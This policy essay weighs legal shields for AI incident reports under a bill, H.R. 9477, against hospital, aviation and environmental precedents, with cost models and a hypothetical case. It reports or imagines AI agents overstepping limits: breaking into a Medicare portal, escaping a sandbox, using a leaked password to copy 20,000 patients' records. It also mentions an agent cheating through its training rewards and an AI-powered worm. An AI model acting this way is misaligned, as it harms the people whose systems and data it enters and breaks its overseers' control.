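Critics can object that under a law like H.R. 9477, a company that told the government everything would still look as if it were hiding something, because the public would see only its silence. Robbennolt's finding about protected apologies doesn't resolve this objection. Participants in those experiments heard the whole apology and learned only that a jury would not hear it, whereas a confidentiality rule would keep the company's account from the public entirely.

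The wiki episode suggests how the public might react to secrecy. OpenAI's report about it to the European Commission did not calm American critics. According to Nolan, Ryan posted about the company's refusal to answer questions from Congress, which led Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, to ask whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering Europe. Florida's voters showed a similar dislike of secrecy when they opened hospitals' incident records to patients.

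Secrecy could also make products less safe, because publicity puts pressure on companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites research showing that US mines had fewer injuries once their operators had to include safety records in reports to investors. It also cites a case in which AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit publicized those gaps.

Confidential reports would also leave outsiders unable to compare companies. *Unmitigated?* found that most of the companies it studied do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks. Investors and researchers therefore can't distinguish a company that manages its risks well without disclosing them from one that ignores them. A regulator that reads confidential reports could tell them apart, but everyone else would have to trust its judgment.

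Supporters of confidentiality can reply that the regulator could still publish summaries that don't name companies, as California plans to do. These summaries might improve trust in the regulator by showing that the reporting system is working and which problems are common, but they can't show whether a particular company deserves trust. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats incident reporting and public information as separate tools and recommends both, which suggests that a confidential system should not replace a company's public disclosures.

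A regulator could go further and publish individual accounts with the names removed, as NASA does for pilots. This would help other developers most, because they need to know how a failure happened, not who was responsible. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so readers could often guess which one an account described. Removing enough detail to prevent that might also remove the explanation that makes the account useful.

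Separate notice to the people harmed would answer more of the objection. Hickson and colleagues state as a principle of communication-and-resolution programs that patients are always entitled to honesty, even when their care was reasonable. A hospital can follow this principle and still keep its internal analysis privileged. Congress could likewise protect a developer's report on the condition that the developer also tell the affected people what happened, why, and what it is doing to prevent a repeat. H.R. 9477 has no such condition.

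The law would have to specify what the notice contains. Most of the patients whom Moore and colleagues interviewed never heard about efforts to prevent a recurrence, although their hospitals had committed to being open, and OpenAI's email to Australia didn't explain why its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. Notice to victims also wouldn't inform the public about incidents with no clear victim, such as the model's escape from its sandbox in July. People would still learn about those only if the company volunteered an account or outsiders discovered what happened.

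## What would carry over to AI developers

Congress has not passed H.R. 9477, so nobody can yet measure what a shield for AI incident reports would do. The evidence has to come from other fields and from incidents that AI companies disclosed without a shield. How much of it applies to AI developers depends on who was disclosing to whom. For example, a rule that makes doctors franker with patients may do little to encourage a company to report an incident to a regulator.

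### The results side by side

OpenAI's disclosures add one result to those from other fields. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The table omits the state AI reporting laws, which have no published results yet.

| Case | Who reports to whom | Protection | Compensation | Litigation | Learning | Trust |
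|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical apology laws | Doctor to patient | Inadmissibility | No | Disputed: faster, smaller settlements (Ho and Liu); more lawsuits against nonsurgeons (McMichael and colleagues) | Not measured | In experiments, people found protected and unprotected apologies equally sincere |
| Communication-and-resolution programs (CRPs) | Hospital to patient | Varies by state | Yes, for substandard care | Fewer claims, or little change | More incident reports; no proof of safer care | 18 of 30 interviewed patients and relatives had a good experience |
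| Patient safety organizations | Hospital to outside experts | Privilege, inadmissibility, confidentiality | No | Not measured | Useful to many hospitals; little national learning | Some hospitals doubt the privilege will hold |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Aviation worker to NASA | Use restriction, confidentiality, waiver of some penalties | No | Not measured | About 100,000 reports a year; effect on safety unknown | No breach of confidentiality by NASA, according to the FAA |
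| EPA's Audit Policy | Company to regulator | Immunity from part of the penalty | No | Not measured | 20 percent fewer accidental releases after disclosure | 17 percent fewer inspections |
| State environmental privilege | Company to itself | Privilege | No | Not measured | Lower toxic emissions, but no more disclosure | Not measured |
| State environmental immunity | Company to regulator | Immunity from penalties | No | Not measured | More disclosure, but higher toxic emissions | Not measured |
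| OpenAI in 2026 | Developer to victims, governments and the public | None | No program | Two lawsuits followed; the role of disclosure is unclear | Other firms found similar incidents | Some praise in July, mostly criticism in September |

Hospitals that offered compensation have the best record on litigation, though no study separates the effect of the money from the effect of the explanation. The environmental programs are closest to an AI developer's situation, because a company reports itself to an agency that can punish it. But companies mostly used EPA's policy to report paperwork violations, which is weak evidence of whether they would report serious ones.

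The main strength of incident reporting in aviation is its steady supply of near-miss reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds that mature high-risk industries build near-miss reporting into their systems for detecting danger, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

### When disclosure costs less than silence

A developer that cares only about cost will disclose an incident when

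D < p × S

where D is the cost of disclosing, p is the chance that someone else exposes the incident, and S is the loss if that happens. S is normally larger than D, because courts, regulators and customers may punish the concealment as well as the incident. Stafford's model of polluters has the same form.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's network. If the developer discloses the break-in, it expects to pay $6 million in lawsuits and $1 million in fines, and to lose $3 million in business. If it stays silent and someone exposes the break-in, those figures rise to $8 million, $2 million and $6 million. With a 25 percent chance of exposure, silence costs $4 million on average and disclosure costs $10 million, so the developer stays silent.

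| Change in the law or in detection | Cost of disclosing | Loss if exposed | Chance of exposure | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $16 million | 25% | $4 million | Silence |
| Inadmissibility | $8 million | $16 million | 25% | $4 million | Silence |
| Immunity from damages and fines for reported incidents | $3 million | $16 million | 25% | $4 million | Disclosure |
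| $10 million penalty for not reporting | $10 million | $26 million | 25% | $6.5 million | Silence |
| Much better outside detection | $10 million | $16 million | 70% | $11.2 million | Disclosure |
| Inadmissibility, the $10 million penalty and somewhat better detection | $8 million | $26 million | 40% | $10.4 million | Disclosure |

Inadmissibility saves the developer only $2 million here, because the injured company can still prove much of its case from logs and testimony. Immunity works, but by leaving that company unpaid. A penalty for silence would have to exceed $24 million to work alone. In the last row, three moderate changes work together, though none would be enough by itself.

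Inadmissibility may do more to make reports candid than to increase their number. A developer can report that its agent entered a network but leave out the exposed credential. If including that detail would add $2 million to the cost of lawsuits, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will discover the omission, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to deter the developer from leaving it out. Inadmissibility removes the $2 million cost, and with it that reason to omit the detail.

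*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how much a regulator should reduce the penalty for people who confess. People will confess if the penalty for confessing is no higher than the penalty for being caught after staying silent, multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the two amounts are equal, people confess but have just as much reason as before to avoid the harmful act. The regulator also needs fewer audits. If it audits a quarter of 100 developers, it carries out 25 audits. If 20 of those developers have had an incident and come forward, it can audit a quarter of the remaining 80, which takes 20 audits.

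In the hypothetical case, this rule would require cutting the cost of disclosure from $10 million to $4 million. Lost business would still account for $3 million, so the law would have to reduce the cost of lawsuits and fines from $7 million to $1 million, which is close to full immunity. A legislature could offer less protection if incidents were more likely to be exposed. If the chance of exposure were 50 percent, silence would cost $8 million, and inadmissibility alone would lower the cost of disclosure to the same amount.

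Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know what they have done, but AI developers often don't. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models laws that require companies to report security breaches. An audit may uncover an unreported breach, but it cannot show whether the company hid the breach or never noticed it. Even with optimistic assumptions about the benefits of reporting, the model predicts that regulators may find it hard to choose a penalty that leaves society better off.

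Penalizing companies both for concealing incidents and for failing to notice them gives them a reason to invest in monitoring, but it also punishes some that made an honest effort. Under H.R. 9477, a U.S. House bill, the reporting period would start only when a developer knows or reasonably believes that a reportable incident has happened. That is fairer, but it gives a careless developer a reason not to look. Since OpenAI's delays came largely from not noticing incidents, failure to detect them may be a bigger problem than deliberate silence.

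Liability itself may also change. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would lower the barriers to third-party lawsuits against developers. Suppose such a law added $5 million to the developer's costs whether it disclosed a break-in or was found out. Disclosure would then be cheaper only if the chance of exposure was above 71 percent, compared with 63 percent before. The law would therefore give the developer more reason to hide break-ins as well as to prevent them.

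### How far hospitals resemble AI developers

A hospital usually knows whom it has injured and can invite the family to a meeting, but an AI developer may have affected thousands of people or may not know whom it affected. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists how to count such cases as an unsolved problem, because one model's failure can spread across many people and separate uses. Developers cannot detect some of these harms. The paper cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

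This difference weakens the case for copying the hospital programs. A hospital that admits an error will probably face one claim, while a developer that announces an incident might face thousands. Private meetings also can't reach victims nobody has identified, so an AI program would need public notices and an easy way for outsiders to report problems.

Some incidents may have no responsible company to hold the meeting. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. This worm also adapts as it spreads. The model's developer might never see a record of such an attack, and legal protection for developers would not encourage the person who released the worm to come forward.

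Hospitals also have a continuing relationship with their patients to protect. Most of the patients Moore and colleagues interviewed kept going to the hospital that had injured them. A company whose network an AI agent entered may never have been the developer's customer, so the developer gains less from its goodwill. The AI case is easier in one respect, because a company like Hugging Face has lawyers and can bargain for itself. But the people who ran the German wiki were in a much weaker position, closer to that of a patient without a lawyer.

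Differences in insurance also make the comparison imperfect. Michigan's hospital owned its insurer, so it could admit fault and make an offer without an outside company's consent. A developer that pays claims from its own funds could do the same, though it might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

Developers that want outside insurance face an unsettled market. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies, and to require explicit coverage when buying from frontier developers. More insurance would not necessarily lead developers to disclose more. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers as a way to limit liability, and that they suppress forensic findings that could prove negligence. Trout and colleagues see evidence of this in cyber insurance and no reason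 to expect AI insurance to be different. An AI developer planning to copy the hospital programs would be wise to get its insurer's agreement before an incident.

### Costs that no shield removes

The largest cost of disclosure may be a fall in the developer's share price. Laube and Böhme cite research that found companies lost 2.1 percent of their market value on average within two days of announcing a security breach. At that rate, a developer worth $500 billion would lose $10.5 billion, more than 10,000 times a $1 million fine. Those breaches happened more than a decade ago, and investors may react differently to an AI incident. A confidential report avoids the loss only until the incident becomes public.

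Investors can also sue. Hoefer notes that Anthropic filed for a planned stock market listing in October. Shareholders in a listed developer could claim that it misled them by hiding a serious incident, especially if the share price fell when the news came out. H.R. 9477 would keep the developer's report to the Commerce Department out of a case against the company, but it would not stop the case. The bill also does not excuse a company from telling investors what securities law requires.

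A candid report can also help competitors. If a company explains that an agent cheated because of how it was rewarded in training, the company reveals something about that training. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that companies report less when they fear exposing intellectual property, citing the lack of verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. Removing the company's name doesn't solve this problem, because competitors can still use the technical explanation. Other developers need that explanation to avoid the same failure, so a rule that keeps it from rivals limits learning.

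Finally, Congress can't bind foreign governments. H.R. 9477 would not stop Australian prosecutors from pursuing the Medicare breach, or the European Commission from acting on what a developer tells it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, argues that European regulators should interpret their reporting duty broadly, based on the rule's purpose, so that incidents like the Hugging Face breach don't go unreported. If they do, developers will have to send Europe more incident reports that no American legal protection covers. A cautious lawyer might write every report for the least protective country likely to receive it.

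### An agent copies a clinic's records

A hypothetical developer is testing an AI agent on a task about medical costs. One of the files it gives the agent contains a working password for a small clinic. The agent logs in and copies 20,000 patients' records to the developer's servers. An engineer had warned a week earlier that the files might contain real passwords. The developer discovers the copying three weeks after it happens, and the clinic still hasn't noticed.

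US health privacy law requires health care companies to report privacy breaches to the authorities and to the people affected, as Laube and Böhme describe. If a clinic learns of a breach, its patients will therefore probably hear about it too. But the clinic may depend on an AI developer to tell it about the breach.

| Regime | What the clinic and patients learn | What the government learns | What other developers learn | Who can still sue |
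|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Whatever the developer chooses to tell the clinic, or outsiders discover | What the clinic reports, if it knows | Nothing, unless someone publishes an account | The clinic and patients, using anything the developer wrote |
| Broad apology law | Possibly more, because an explanation is safer | The same as with no protection | The same as with no protection | The clinic and patients, but without the apology as evidence |
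| Shield for reports, as in H.R. 9477 | Nothing, unless the developer or the government decides to tell them | The cause and other details that Commerce requires | Whatever Commerce can share without breaking confidentiality | The clinic and patients, if they find out and have independent evidence |
| CRP with notice and compensation | What happened, why, and what the developer is changing | What the clinic reports, and more if the program requires it | Only what the program requires the developer to share | Anyone who has not accepted a settlement |

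Without protection, the developer has most of the control over disclosure. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such episodes. The state AI laws would not require a report here, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage is far too small. The developer might send the clinic a short notice that omits the engineer's warning, because the clinic could read that warning to a jury.

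The patients could also sue, but they might not succeed. Laube and Böhme observe that companies faced few compensation claims under California's early breach notification law because Americans have no general right to information privacy. A patient would have to show that this breach, rather than another leak, caused a particular harm.

A broad apology law like British Columbia's would let the developer send the clinic a letter with a full explanation at less risk. The clinic could not use the letter as evidence, but it would learn about the engineer's warning and could demand the original message. This makes inadmissibility unusually good for victims if the developer writes the letter. Apology laws do not require the developer to write one, and most American versions would not cover it.

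If the Commerce Department had designated the model, H.R. 9477 would require the developer to tell the department about the copying and its known cause, but nobody would have to tell the clinic. The department could use the report to respond to a public safety risk, and might contact the clinic on that basis. It could also decide that records on a developer's server pose no such risk. The clinic and its patients would keep their right to sue over the breach, but they might never hear about it.

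Under a program modeled on the hospitals', the developer would first call the clinic. It would then secure the copied records, investigate, explain the password and the ignored warning, and pay for the harm. If notices and credit monitoring cost $40 a patient, the bill would be $800,000. Giving each patient $500 as well would add $10 million. Unlike a hospital, the developer could not negotiate with 20,000 people one by one, so it would need a standard offer, with a way for patients who suffered more to ask for more.

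The clinic would also need a way to check the explanation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* identifies three kinds of useful information: activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools the agent used. The logs could show which records the agent opened, and its written reasoning might show whether it knew that it lacked permission. The documentation could show how the password got into the test. The developer holds almost all of this information, so an offer based on its own investigation deserves the same suspicion as a hospital's offer.

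### The case against protection

Opponents of protection can make a strong argument from this example. The patients never agreed to take part in the test. The developer ignored a warning, and the fear of paying for such mistakes is one of the few things that makes companies listen to their engineers. Legal protection would reduce that fear and let the company that caused the harm decide which facts to protect. And since OpenAI and Anthropic already disclose incidents without it, the public might give up evidence in return for reports it would have received anyway.

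Some evidence supports the claim about deterrence. *Fool Me Twice?* (2019) examined data breaches between 2005 and 2016 and found that policies that made a breach more expensive reduced a company's later breaches by up to 50 percent, depending on the policy. Some of that decline could reflect breaches that companies failed to report, since higher costs also give companies more reason to hide them. But the result is consistent with Guerrero and Innes's finding that toxic emissions were higher under state immunity laws.

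The best approach is to protect what a developer says about an incident but keep the developer liable for the harm. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the opposite approach, in which companies receive immunity in exchange for audits and transparency. In principle, immunity encourages companies to be fully open. But it also prevents injured parties from claiming damages, and developers don't need immunity to be candid if they mainly fear having their own words read to a jury. A legislature could still reduce fines for developers that report incidents, as the EPA does for companies that disclose violations, and deny the reduction to repeat offenders.

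A shield could also help a developer hide evidence. The developer might send Commerce every damaging document it has and then argue that the documents are part of a protected report. Florida's Supreme Court had a similar worry about hospitals' incident reports. The engineer's warning is the kind of document a developer would most want to hide this way.

Kentucky's ruling on Marietta Jones's fall suggests that the shield would cover a developer's new analysis of the cause, but not the logs, messages and incident records that already existed. The developer would also have to keep those records. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve. H.R. 9477 would let the Commerce Department inspect a developer's records and question people under oath, so it could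 check whether a report left out the warning. A developer that knowingly left it out should lose the protection.

The hardest objection to answer is that victims may be left without proof. Congress could make the shield depend on promptly notifying the clinic and giving it the relevant logs. This would work only if the developer knew whom it had harmed and chose to comply. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source, which would help a clinic that noticed a strange login. It also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. The investigators could publish findings of fact for the clinic to use in court, while the developer's own analysis stayed privileged. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods proposed a similar arrangement for cyber breaches.

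Engineers may say less to an investigator whose findings will reach a jury. Europe's aviation rules suggest a partial solution, protecting individuals but not the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to EU Regulation 376/2014, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details and a "just culture", in which people aren't punished for honest mistakes. McGregor likewise wants AI companies to adopt the blameless approach to failure that he credits for aviation's reporting systems. In the clinic case, the employee who overlooked the password could speak without fear of dismissal, and the developer would still have to pay.

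Nobody yet has the evidence to judge the objection that developers would report incidents without legal protection, but a trial could supply it. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. The White House may have started something similar. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website that relies on an unnamed official, says the Super Intelligence Force advised agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still take action, so the policy would show more about whether fear of federal regulators deters reporting than about whether fear of lawsuits does.

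Outside reviewers could measure candor in a pilot by scoring each report on whether it gives the cause, the earlier warnings and the developer's own mistakes. The government would learn little about candor from only counting reports. The reviewers would also need to score reports from before the pilot, including those that OpenAI published without any promise of protection.
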